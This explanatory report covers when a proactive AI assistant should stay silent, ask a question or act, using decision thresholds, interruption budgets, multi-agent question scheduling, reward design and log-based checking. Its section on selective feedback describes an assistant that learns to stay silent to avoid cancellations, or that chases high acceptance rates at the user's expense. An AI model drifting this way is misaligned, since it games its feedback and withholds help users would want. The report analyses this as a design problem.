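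Waiting doesn't help if the assistant would do the same thing whatever it saw. If her reply could only move p to 0.8 or 0.2, the assistant would have to ask in either case. It should also ask at once if the room is likely to be taken soon. If the loss from delay were 2 minutes instead of 0.4, waiting would be worth 3.7 minutes.

An assistant can also wait for a better moment even if it doesn't expect to learn anything in the meantime. Suppose p is 0.3, and a question takes 4 minutes of the user's time while she is writing a report but 1 minute once she has finished. Asking now is worth −1 minute, while asking later is worth 2 minutes, minus any loss from the delay. An assistant that considered each message only once would stay silent and never return to it.

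### LookOut's timing study

LookOut's designers studied a much shorter wait, the time a user needs to read a message before she is ready for help with it. They had the program record how long users stayed on a message before starting the scheduling service themselves. Horvitz collected these times from "several users" and found that they rose with message length along a roughly S-shaped curve, slowly for short messages, then faster, before levelling off for long ones. His plot for one user covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes, or about 400 words, and waits of up to 10 seconds.

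By default, LookOut delayed its offers using a timing model based on these findings. It could also learn a user's own pattern by recording the length of each message and how long the user waited before starting the service, then fitting a series of straight lines to the data. Users could instead set a fixed delay.

Horvitz also suggests making the value of each outcome depend on time, so that an offer made too early would score lower. This would take more work than a separate delay, but the assistant could then weigh the user's readiness against the urgency of the message. For example, it could interrupt her reading if the message was about a meeting starting in five minutes.

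The study is weak evidence about interruptions. Horvitz doesn't report whether people preferred the delayed offers to immediate ones. The times also come only from messages that led a user to start the service, so they show when someone who wants help is ready for it, but not how much an offer disturbs someone who doesn't want it. A delay of a few seconds may help that user, because she may close the message before the offer appears and the assistant can then drop it.

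### Interruptions during longer tasks

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested when to offer suggestions during real work. For five days, 15 professional developers used a programming tool that suggested improvements to their code without being asked. The tool could make a suggestion when a developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, rejected one of the AI's proposed edits, or made a commit, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history.

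The tool made 229 offers. Developers engaged with 52% of those that followed a commit and dismissed 62% of those that followed a rejected edit. This fits the idea that people mind an interruption less between tasks than during one. But the tool also offered different things at these two moments, a review of finished work after a commit and more help with something it had just got wrong after a rejected edit. Some developers may have dismissed the second kind of offer because they were tired of the AI rather than because they were busy.

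Even well-timed suggestions took developers 45 seconds on average to interpret, although this was less than half the time they spent interpreting help they had requested. A question about a meeting should take less time, but a designer who counts only the time it takes to click an answer will set q too low.

In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that had no rule for timing its comments. They built the assistant, PEARL, for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, in which players place and link elements on a board. PEARL commented on every new link, with no minimum time between comments, unless the player switched this feature off. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a tool that displayed other players' solutions without interpreting them.

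At least five of the ten players minimised PEARL or stopped using it. Average frustration was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the other tool. Four players said the interruptions were a drawback, and one of them complained of getting feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates". Li and colleagues report that players rarely objected to the content of this help, and that several who disliked the interruptions valued the same kind of explanation when they asked for it.

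The content was also partly to blame, though. Three players found the responses generic or repetitive, and one read a comment about an element that was no longer on the board. The study didn't test a version of PEARL that commented only when asked, so we can't tell how much of the frustration came from the timing. Unrequested help can also spoil the pleasure of solving a puzzle, so players may mind it more than people doing a chore such as booking a meeting room.

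### Interruption budgets

An *interruption budget* limits how many questions an assistant may ask during a task or a period. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions per task with eight language models. The customer service tasks covered retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Identity checks and confirmations that the service's rules required didn't count towards the budget.

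Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention the questions took. Each question counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model rated both qualities. To check the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention total to be more tiring 75% of the time.

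With no limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task and earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 94% | 80% |

The share of total reward overstates how well budgets perform, because the agents would have earned about 35 points without asking anything. With a budget of one question, they lose half of the reward that asking adds. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a budget suits users who would give up more than about 2 points of reward to save one unit of attention. Other users are better off with no limit.

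The best limit on questions also depends on the model. On the telecoms tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued a unit of attention at 3 points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

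Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%, so a designer who wants a firm limit has to enforce it outside the prompt. If the limit applies to messages, an agent can still put several questions into one message. The agents' messages contained about two questions each.

A budget doesn't ensure that the agent asks the right questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step, in which the model checked each proposed question against a record of what the customer had already said and what the agent had found. The review reduced attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, it discarded good questions as well as bad ones.

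Asking too few questions can also be a bigger problem than asking too many. Even with no limit on questions, agents in the shopping tasks discovered only 31% of the customers' unstated requirements. All the customers were simulated, and each question budget covered a single task, so the results don't show how many questions a real user would put up with in a day.

### How a budget raises the cost of a question

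A limit on questions changes the thresholds because asking one now uses up a chance to ask a better one later. Suppose the assistant may ask three questions a day, and five messages arrive about larger meetings. The value of an answer is calculated with the earlier formulas, and each question takes 1 minute of the user's time.

| Goal probability | Value of an answer | Value after subtracting q | Best choice with three questions |
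|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Stay silent |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | Act |

The assistant should ask about all five unless the number of questions is limited. If it can ask only three, it should choose the three most valuable, and the user loses the 1.5 minutes that the other two would have saved her.

The assistant can make the same choices by adding a penalty to q. Any penalty between 1 and 2 minutes works, because the best question the assistant gives up is worth 1 minute and the least valuable one it asks is worth 2. A penalty of 1.5 minutes raises q to 2.5, which raises the silence–ask threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers the ask–act threshold from 0.95 to 0.875. This penalty is the shadow price in Tang and colleagues' scheme. The user doesn't lose the extra 1.5 minutes when the assistant asks; they account for a better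 question that the assistant might have to give up by asking this one.

A question budget therefore makes the assistant both act without asking and stay silent more often. In the example, it books the meeting at a probability of 0.9, accepting a 10% chance of a wrong booking, when it would otherwise have asked first. So requests for permission and checks before irreversible actions shouldn't count towards the budget.

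A price also helps the assistant spread its questions over the day. If it uses all three by noon, it has to rely on the act–silence threshold of 0.667 in the afternoon. It would then book a meeting at p = 0.7, even though asking would have gained the user 5 more minutes. The assistant doesn't know in the morning which messages will arrive, so it has to estimate the price from earlier days and raise it if questions run out too fast. Tang and colleagues warn that a fixed price may not keep the total within the budget, so the designer has to check the total as well.

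Setting a minimum value for questions is useful only if the assistant can estimate what an answer is worth. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that allowed a question only if its estimated value exceeded a fixed level. A strict version of the rule cut questions from 3.40 to 1.73 per task for three GPT models. But when both methods demanded equal attention, agents with a simple limit on questions earned 4.2 more points of reward than agents using the rule. The rule estimated how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty rather than how much it would improve the result. Among the questions that an earlier version of the rule approved, these estimates did not correlate with the judging model's ratings. When estimates are this poor, a designer should use a simple limit instead.

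### Several agents sharing one user

If several agents work for the same person, a question from one can delay the answer another is waiting for. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this situation. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the information or work on parts of the task that don't need it. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. She is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes the costs of delay, searching, interrupting her and the time she spends answering.

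The simplest case is a single agent with no other work left. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer, so the next search's chance of success falls to 14% after two failures and 2% after five.

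The agent needs one threshold for when to ask and another for when to stop searching while its question is waiting, both expressed as a number of failed searches. In the example, the manager is available in half of the periods. A period of delay costs 1 unit, her answer also costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. Once the agent has asked, a successful search avoids the need for her answer and an average wait of two periods, which together cost 3 units. After four failures, another search has a 4.3% chance of success and is worth 0.13 units, slightly more than it costs. After five failures, another search is worth 0.07 units, so the agent should stop.

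The threshold for asking depends on the cost of interrupting the manager:

| Cost of an interruption | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 units or less | 0 |
| 3 units | 1 |
| 8 units | 3 |
| 60 units | 6 |

Before the agent asks, a successful search also spares the user an interruption. Once it has asked, the interruption has already happened, so the agent has less reason to keep searching. With an interruption cost of 60, the agent should therefore ask only after six failed searches, but if it had already asked, it would stop searching after five.

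The paper proves that an agent can be better off asking sooner when it has other work to do. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for the manager, so it should search the records first. An agent that still has prices to compare can ask at once and compare them while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one example, the probability that the manager has to answer is 0.5 without the extra work and 0.75 with it. This result is sensitive to the penalty for an interruption. By the paper's formula, both agents should search first if the penalty is 1.2 units instead of 1.

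The number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention. Letting agents withdraw a question when they find the answer themselves can lead them to ask more often while lowering the total cost. A strict limit would prevent some of these useful early questions.

### Why the agents need a common plan

A designer might give each waiting question a score based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, and have the manager answer the highest score first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no score calculated from each task alone always gives the best order. In its example, the manager is always available:

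- Task A is urgent, and the records contain its answer with a probability of 0.75.
- Task B is less urgent, and the records contain its answer with a probability of 0.10.
- Task C is the least urgent, and only the manager knows the answer.

| Waiting tasks | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

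When only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first because it is urgent. When C is also waiting, she should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent can search the records while she answers B, and the search will probably succeed, leaving her free to answer C next. A fixed score for each question can't rank A above B in one case and below it in the other.

Finding the exact best plan takes too much computation when there are many tasks. The paper therefore proposes a method that calculates the loss from the delays each pair of tasks would cause each other, then adds up these losses. Suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents can do nothing without her answer. If each period of delay means a loss of 4 units for one task and 1 for the other, she should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average,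 so sharing the manager leads to a loss of 2 units.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task, rather than from coordinating the agents. A version that did this but ignored the delays to other tasks came within 1.24% of the best plan. Coordination mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks it saved 12%. In a small test with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks, when searching was expensive, coordination saved 11% if the manager was rarely available, although the results varied widely, and nothing if she was always available.

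The model assumes that the manager's answers and all successful searches are correct. A search that returns a record with an outdated delivery date would count as a success in the model, but could lead to a bad purchase in practice. The model also assumes that an agent never acts on a guess, so wrong actions can't occur and the model has no H. It can help decide when to search, when to ask and whose question comes first, but it can't set the ask–act threshold.

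The method also needs estimates of how likely the records are to contain the answer, how well a search works and how often the manager is available. When the researchers gave it wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best plan's, but in the worst case it was 10% higher. When the estimate of the manager's availability was too low, the version without coordination did better.

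People also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, which the model doesn't allow. Suppose a question takes one minute, 0.7 for the interruption and 0.3 for the answer. Five questions then take 5 minutes if asked separately and 2.2 if asked together. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, point out that grouping requests can delay urgent decisions. Their prototype shows a question at the edge of the screen until the user reads or dismisses it, but they report no tests with users. An assistant could show non-urgent questions there and interrupt her only for urgent ones. Once it has interrupted her, each further question takes only 0.3 minutes, so questions about larger meetings are worth adding whenever p is between 0.03 and 0.985.

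## Building the thresholds into an assistant and checking them in use

The designer now has figures for B, H, q and the value of the user's attention, and an estimate of p for each message, but the assistant still has to use them. A program can calculate the value of each option for every message, a developer can write the rule into the model's instructions, the user can choose a setting, or training can reward the model for choosing well. These methods differ in who can change a threshold later and how easy it is to tell what the threshold is.

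### Computing the values at run time

In the most direct method, the language model reads the colleague's message, drafts the invitation and estimates how likely the user is to want it. An ordinary program then recalibrates that probability, looks up B, H and q for this type of action, drops any option the user hasn't authorised and picks the best remaining one. Only this program can send the invitation, so the model can't skip the comparison.

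The thresholds then change with the costs. If the calendar shows that the user is giving a presentation, the program can raise the cost of asking, q, from 1 minute to 4, which raises the silence–ask threshold for a larger meeting from 0.10 to 0.40 until she finishes. The program can also record the expected values behind each decision, such as 8.3 minutes for asking and 7.9 for acting on a message with a goal probability of 0.93. If she complains about the question, the designer can see how close the decision was and check whether the probability or one of the costs was wrong.

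The method depends on the accuracy of those numbers. In the *PRISM* test described earlier, a threshold computed from costs did worse than a fixed one because the probabilities were poor. Tang and colleagues see the same weakness in any system that relies on an explicit model of the user. Such a system can compare acting now with waiting, but errors in the model lead to bad choices, and planning takes computing time. They write that fixed rules need little computing time, but a threshold that suits one user may not suit another.

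The designer also has to decide what the program should do when it has no recorded costs for a type of action. Asking is the safest default, because a needless question about a harmless action takes only a minute of the user's time.

### What developers' written rules say

Writing the rule into the model's instructions takes much less work. A designer could write, "Ask before sending an invitation unless you are at least 95% sure that the user wants it." But the model may not apply the rule precisely. In the robot experiment described earlier, models did not change how often they asked when the stated penalty for asking changed fourfold.

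OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives different advice for conversation and for action. In conversation, when a request is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that holds up under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When it can take actions and the user's goals are unclear, it should be more cautious and try to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. It should lean towards asking before a potentially costly action if, for example, the user may have mistyped an instruction or pasted it from a web page without reading it.

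OpenAI says that acting can have lasting effects the user did not want, such as a sent email, a deleted file or money spent. H includes all of these. OpenAI also says that confirming every step would often be impractical, which concerns q, and that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. This habit would make later questions less useful, because it raises f, the probability that the user approves an action she doesn't want. In the formulas for fallible answers, a higher f raises the silence–ask threshold.

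OpenAI's main solution is for the assistant and the user to agree in advance on a "scope of autonomy". The scope defines what the assistant may do, how much time it may take, how much money it may spend and when it must stop for approval. It must also include a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends one message to confirm the dates, the hotel's location, the transfers, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. If checking the message takes 3 minutes and replaces a dozen one-minute questions, the user saves 9 minutes.

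The assistant must not go beyond the scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Suppose an assistant reads the colleague's message but the user has never told it to handle meetings. Under OpenAI's rule, it may offer to book the meeting but may not send an invitation, even at a goal probability of 0.999. The ask–act threshold applies only to actions within the scope. Tang and colleagues' record of permissions works the same way.

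OpenAI also wants its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The assistant suggests showing her the list of newsletters first and archiving the emails instead of deleting them, which lowers H.

None of this sets a threshold. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance against goals such as finishing quickly, rather than a mechanical rule. Two models could therefore both follow it and still ask at quite different probabilities. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not when to ask. The notes also mention small changes without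 specifying them.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the company's Claude models, relies less on separate rules than the version it replaced. Anthropic says it now explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants so that models can apply broad principles in new situations, but it accepts that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable. A model given the reasons why a mistaken invitation is harmful may handle a kind of action that no rule mentions. But a designer can't tell from the explanation whether the model will ask at 0.90 or only below 0.60.

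A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI calls its document a target and gives several reasons its models fall short of it. Training can't cover every situation, and it may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something else. A model may also behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new cases.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow their developers' published rules. It tested them with prompts written for each rule that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, and had each developer's models judge their own responses. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. These models are now old, and OpenAI reports that its newer ones comply better.

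Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. One of OpenAI's rules limited models to generic advice in dangerous situations, so the judging models marked down responses that explained how to perform CPR. An instruction such as "always confirm before contacting anyone" could cause a similar problem when the user just told the assistant to reply to her colleague.

Tests like these are also too small to verify a high threshold. Ahmed and colleagues used 20 prompts per rule, and a model that passed all 20 could still break the rule up to 14% of the time. That is too often for an assistant that should be wrong in fewer than 5% of its actions.

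### Letting the user enter values or thresholds

As mentioned earlier, Horvitz let LookOut's users either enter the value of each outcome or set the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz put the values on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger meeting, a wanted booking is the best outcome, which scores 1, and an unwanted booking is the worst, which scores 0. The other outcomes fall in between, in proportion to the minutes gained or lost.

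| Outcome | Minutes | Exact score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, wanted | +10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, wanted | +9 | 0.967 | 1.0 |
| Silence, wanted or not | 0 | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| Ask, unwanted | −1 | 0.633 | 0.6 |
| Act, unwanted | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Few people could give the exact scores, and small errors matter. Rounding the scores raises the silence–ask threshold from 0.10 to 0.25 and the ask–act threshold from 0.95 to 1, so the assistant never books anything without asking. The loss from asking a question is only a thirtieth of the scale, and rounding to one decimal place either removes it or triples it. A designer who wants users to enter values should therefore ask them for minutes or for the trade-offs described earlier.

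Two thresholds are easier to enter, but they don't change when the costs do. Suppose the user has chosen 0.10 and 0.95, and an update then lets her cancel any unwanted booking in 2 minutes. The ask–act threshold should fall to 0.5, but the stored setting stays at 0.95, so the assistant keeps asking questions that are no longer worth her time.

The assistant can avoid this by using the threshold formulas in reverse, as described earlier, to convert the settings into costs. Settings of 0.10 and 0.95 imply that B is 10 times q and H is 20 times q, which also gives an act–silence threshold of 0.667. The assistant can store these ratios and adjust them when circumstances change, such as when an undo button is available or the user is busy. The user then gets the simpler setting, and the thresholds still change with the circumstances.

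### The threshold implied by a reward

Developers also train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Any reward that depends on being right or wrong implies a threshold, whether or not the developer calculated it.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets 0 for responding "I don't know". If its answer is correct with probability p, its average score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the developer therefore has to set k to t/(1 − t).

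| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target in their instructions and penalise wrong answers accordingly. Its examples pair thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The middle pair appears to be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 0.667. The larger meeting has the same threshold between acting and staying silent, because a wrong booking loses twice what a wanted one gains.

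According to the paper, the penalty would ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a general test of knowledge, but the designer of a booking assistant has a narrower task and can measure B and H for it.

Stating the target in the instructions could also let a developer train one model to follow different thresholds. For every target, the best rule is to answer if the probability of being correct is above it and otherwise to say "I don't know", so the developer could vary the target during training. Without a stated target, changing the threshold would mean training the model again.

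A reward for an assistant that can also ask needs a value for every outcome. For the larger meeting, these are the minutes in the table above. A model that maximises their average will stay silent below 0.10, ask up to 0.95 and act above that. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change these thresholds, but leaving one out does. If the developer leaves out the minute lost to a question, the model should ask about every message unless it is certain of the answer. Tang and colleagues point out that a model whose training never offers silence as an option learns what to say but can't learn when to stay silent.

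In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a search assistant with a simpler reward. In one of their datasets, labels show whether the assistant should answer, ask for clarification or decline to answer. The assistant earns 1 point for the right kind of response and loses half a point for any other. This score counts half as much as the score for answer quality.

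All mistakes therefore receive the same penalty. If a kind of response is right with probability p, its average reward is p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5p − 0.5, so this part of the reward is always highest for the kind most likely to be right. Suppose the probability is 0.45 for answering, 0.40 for asking and 0.15 for declining. Answering then averages 0.175, asking 0.10 and declining −0.275.

The penalty discourages needless clarifications and refusals, as Mo and colleagues say, but it discourages missing clarifications just as much. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 would not change the order of the three options, because the same penalty would apply to each of them when wrong. The increase would only make the kind of response matter more relative to the quality of the answer.

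Equal penalties may do little harm in a search tool, where the user can ask again. For the larger meeting, equal penalties would lower the threshold for acting rather than staying silent from 0.667 to 0.5.

Someone who knows what the user wanted would never label "ask" as the right choice, because acting or staying silent would have been better. Labels of this kind therefore have to reflect what the assistant could have known at the time, and the people who write them have to decide how much doubt justifies a question. The threshold then depends on their unwritten judgment. Rewarding the assistant for outcomes measured in minutes avoids this, because asking about a doubtful message earns more on average without anyone having to label it.

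### Which method to use

| Method | Who can change the threshold | What happens when costs change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed at run time | The designer, or the user through the costs | The thresholds move at once | Needs good probabilities and costs |
| Written instruction | Whoever writes the instruction | Someone has to rewrite it | The model may not apply it precisely |
| User setting | The user | It stays where she left it | She sees some errors and not others |
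| Training reward | The developer | Usually needs new training | Nobody can read the threshold from the model |

For actions that could do real harm, the best choice seems to be a program that computes the values at run time. It can take its probabilities from a model improved by training, how harmful each error would be from the user's setting, and the list of permitted actions from written rules. An instruction alone is enough when a wrong action does little damage, such as suggesting the wrong web page.

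Rewards are useful when a choice is too fast or too varied for a separate program, such as whether to clarify a word in the middle of a conversation. But Tang and colleagues list poorly chosen rewards and unrealistic simulated users among the typical failures of this method. A model trained with a simulated user who never tires of questions won't learn that real users do. The developer therefore has to test whether the trained model behaves according to the threshold the reward implies.

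### Checking the thresholds against the records

If the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, the thresholds can be used to predict how often it will be wrong. When the probability that the user wants an action is just above the ask–act threshold of 0.95, about one action in twenty should be unwanted. When it is just above the silence–ask threshold of 0.10, the user should answer no to about nine questions in ten.

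The options break even at these error rates, even though the rates may look bad. If one booking in twenty is wrong, the user loses 20 minutes, as much as she would lose to twenty questions. If nine questions in ten are needless, she loses 9 minutes on those nine and gains 9 from the tenth.

Errors should be rarer further from the thresholds, which gives limits for larger groups of messages:

- Fewer than 5% of all actions should be unwanted.
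- The user should say yes to between 10% and 95% of all questions.
- She should have wanted the action in fewer than 10% of the cases where the assistant stayed silent.

A designer can check the first two limits without knowing the probability for any single message. But small samples can mislead. Of 200 bookings just above the ask–act threshold, about 10 should be unwanted, but any number from 4 to 16 would be normal. With only 40 such bookings, there is a 13% chance that none will be unwanted.

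The limits test only the probabilities, so the designer also has to keep measuring the costs. Suppose 5% of the bookings just above the threshold are unwanted, as predicted, but the user needs 40 minutes to fix each one instead of 20. The probabilities are accurate, but the ask–act threshold should rise to 0.975.

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The user undoes more than 5% of actions | Probabilities near 0.95 are too high | Recalibrate, and ask more in the meantime |
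| She undoes fewer than 5%, but each takes longer than expected | H is too low | Measure H again and raise the ask–act threshold |
| She says yes to more than 95% of questions and rarely cancels | Probabilities are too low | Recalibrate, or offer to book without asking |
| She says yes to nearly everything and often cancels later | She approves without reading | Show the finished invitation, and ask about fewer doubtful meetings |
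| She says no to more than 90% of questions | Low probabilities are not low enough | Recalibrate |
| She ignores many questions | The timing is bad, or q is too low | Ask at a better moment and measure q again |
| She requests the action herself after more than 10% of silences | Probabilities are too low | Recalibrate |
| She rarely requests it, but would have welcomed more offers | q is too high or B is too low | Measure both again and lower the silence–ask threshold |
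| She makes few complaints and gets few offers | The assistant may have learned to stay silent | Make some offers at random |

Complaints alone are not enough for the designer to tell these causes apart. Tang and colleagues recommend recording every occasion when the assistant could have stepped in, including those when it did nothing. Each entry should include what the assistant could observe, which actions it was allowed to take, what it chose and how confident it was. It should also show whether the user saw the offer, accepted it, rejected it or undid the result.

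An overall accuracy figure is much less useful, because if one message in twenty calls for a booking, an assistant that always stays silent is right 95% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest also counting false interventions per hour. If the user says no to 10 of 20 questions in an eight-hour day, the assistant has asked 1.25 needless questions an hour. She may find this too many even if each question was worth asking on its own.

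Predicting failures well doesn't ensure that stepping in helps. Tang and colleagues cite research in which a system predicted an agent's failures well, but the agent succeeded less often when the system stepped in. An intervention can rescue a failing task, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. The designer has to compare results with and without the intervention, which can't be done from records of complaints.

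### How silence hides missed help

If the assistant books an unwanted meeting, the user cancels it, and if it asks a needless question, she says no. But if it stays silent about a meeting she wanted, the mistake often leaves no record. Tang and colleagues call this *selective feedback*, because the assistant's own choices determine which of its errors it can learn from.

Suppose an assistant that can't ask receives 100 messages about larger meetings, each with a goal probability of 0.9. If it books every meeting, the user gains 700 minutes overall and cancels 10 bookings. If it stays silent, she gains no time but has nothing to cancel, so an assistant that learns to avoid cancellations will stay silent.

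The effect builds up. Suppose the assistant raises its act–silence threshold by 0.01 after each cancellation. About 240 such bookings will produce about 24 cancellations, which raise the threshold from 0.667 to 0.907. The assistant then stops acting on these messages, although all 24 cancellations could be errors that the original threshold allowed for. It also stops receiving evidence that acting was right.

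Learning from acceptance instead of complaints doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues warn that this approach favours moments when people readily accept help and may overlook others who would benefit. Suppose 20 messages have a goal probability of 0.9 and 80 have a probability of 0.3. If the assistant asks only about the first 20, the user says yes to 90% of its questions and gains 160 minutes. If it asks about all 100, the user says yes to only 42% but gains 320 minutes. An assistant that aims for a high acceptance rate would ask only about the first 20 and give up half the gain.

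LookOut partly solved this by learning from cases where the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, even if it had offered nothing. An assistant can similarly treat a manual booking after it stayed silent as a likely case of missed help. This won't reveal meetings she booked days later or forgot to book, and help may have been worth most for the forgotten ones.

LookOut also had a mode in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon. In this mode, it could mark the icon with a red check whenever it would otherwise have acted on its own. If the user then pointed at the icon, LookOut could show what it would have done. A designer could use the same idea to test new thresholds before letting the assistant apply them.

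A modern assistant could also show the user a weekly list of messages it left alone and let her tick those where she would have liked help. Checking 50 lines might take her 3 minutes, while answering 50 separate questions might take 50 minutes. But her view of a meeting may have changed by the end of the week, so she may tick some messages where she would have declined help at the time.

### Making some offers at random

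The assistant can find out what it misses by occasionally asking when it would normally stay silent. Suppose 1,000 messages fall below the silence–ask threshold, with an average stated probability of 0.04, and the assistant asks about a random 5% of them, or 50 messages. If its probabilities are right, the user will say yes to about two. She loses 50 minutes to the questions and gains 20 from the bookings, a net loss of 30 minutes over 1,000 messages.

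If she says yes 10 times instead, the true probability is probably closer to 0.20. Each message the assistant asked about represents 20 messages, so it would have missed about 200 wanted bookings if it had always stayed silent.

The assistant should also record the probability with which it made each choice. The designer can then use old records to estimate how a different rule would have performed, a method called *inverse propensity weighting*. Each result counts in proportion to how likely the new rule was to make that choice, divided by how likely the old rule was to make it:

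estimated value = average of (new probability ÷ old probability) × result

To estimate the effect of asking about all 1,000 messages, the designer gives each of the 50 questions a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The silences get a weight of 0 because the new rule would never stay silent. The 10 yeses gain 9 minutes each and the 40 noes lose 1 minute each, for a net gain of 50 minutes. Multiplying by 20 and dividing by 1,000 gives a gain of 1 minute per message.

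The 95% interval for this estimate runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 minutes, so 50 questions are barely enough to suggest that asking is better than silence. The method also can't assess a choice that the old rule never made. If the assistant had always stayed silent below the threshold, the old probability of asking would be 0, and no weighting could make up for the missing answers.

Sequences of choices are harder still, because an early question can affect how the user responds to later ones. The weights also multiply across the sequence, so a run of three questions, each asked with a probability of 5%, gets a weight of 8,000 and could dominate the result. Tang and colleagues describe estimators that reduce this problem, but they still need complete records and some chance of every choice the new rule might make.

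Random choices do the least harm near the thresholds, where the options are almost equally good. Asking instead of staying silent at a goal probability of 0.08 loses the user 0.2 minutes on average, as does asking instead of acting at 0.96. An assistant can therefore experiment more often near the thresholds, which is also where the designer most needs to know whether they are in the right place.

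Occasional questions above the ask–act threshold also reveal wrong actions that the user might not have noticed. The assistant should not randomly choose to act where it would normally ask, because at a goal probability of 0.5 that would lose the user 9 minutes on average. It should never experiment with actions that are irreversible or that the user hasn't authorised.

Tang and colleagues suggest *micro-randomised trials*, which randomise whether the assistant steps in at each opportunity. They would allow these only where there is real doubt about which option is better, and with ethical approval and safeguards. Users should also know that some questions are experimental. These questions take as much attention as any others, so they have to count towards the interruption budget.

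One user may not produce enough answers. If an assistant makes 200 bookings a year for her and asks first about 5% of them, it gets 10 answers, too few to tell a 5% error rate from a 15% one. The designer may have to pool answers from many users. Old answers also become misleading when a user's preferences change. Tang and colleagues recommend testing an updated assistant on later periods, on different users, and on a fixed set of old cases to check that it hasn't become worse at them.

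A user's yes to a random offer of help doesn't show that she was better off for it weeks later. There is little evidence on such longer-term effects. Of the 13 test sets and studies of proactive assistants that Tang and colleagues compared in detail, only three tested different conditions or policies against each other. Two of those used simulated users, and the third observed 12 people for about an hour each.
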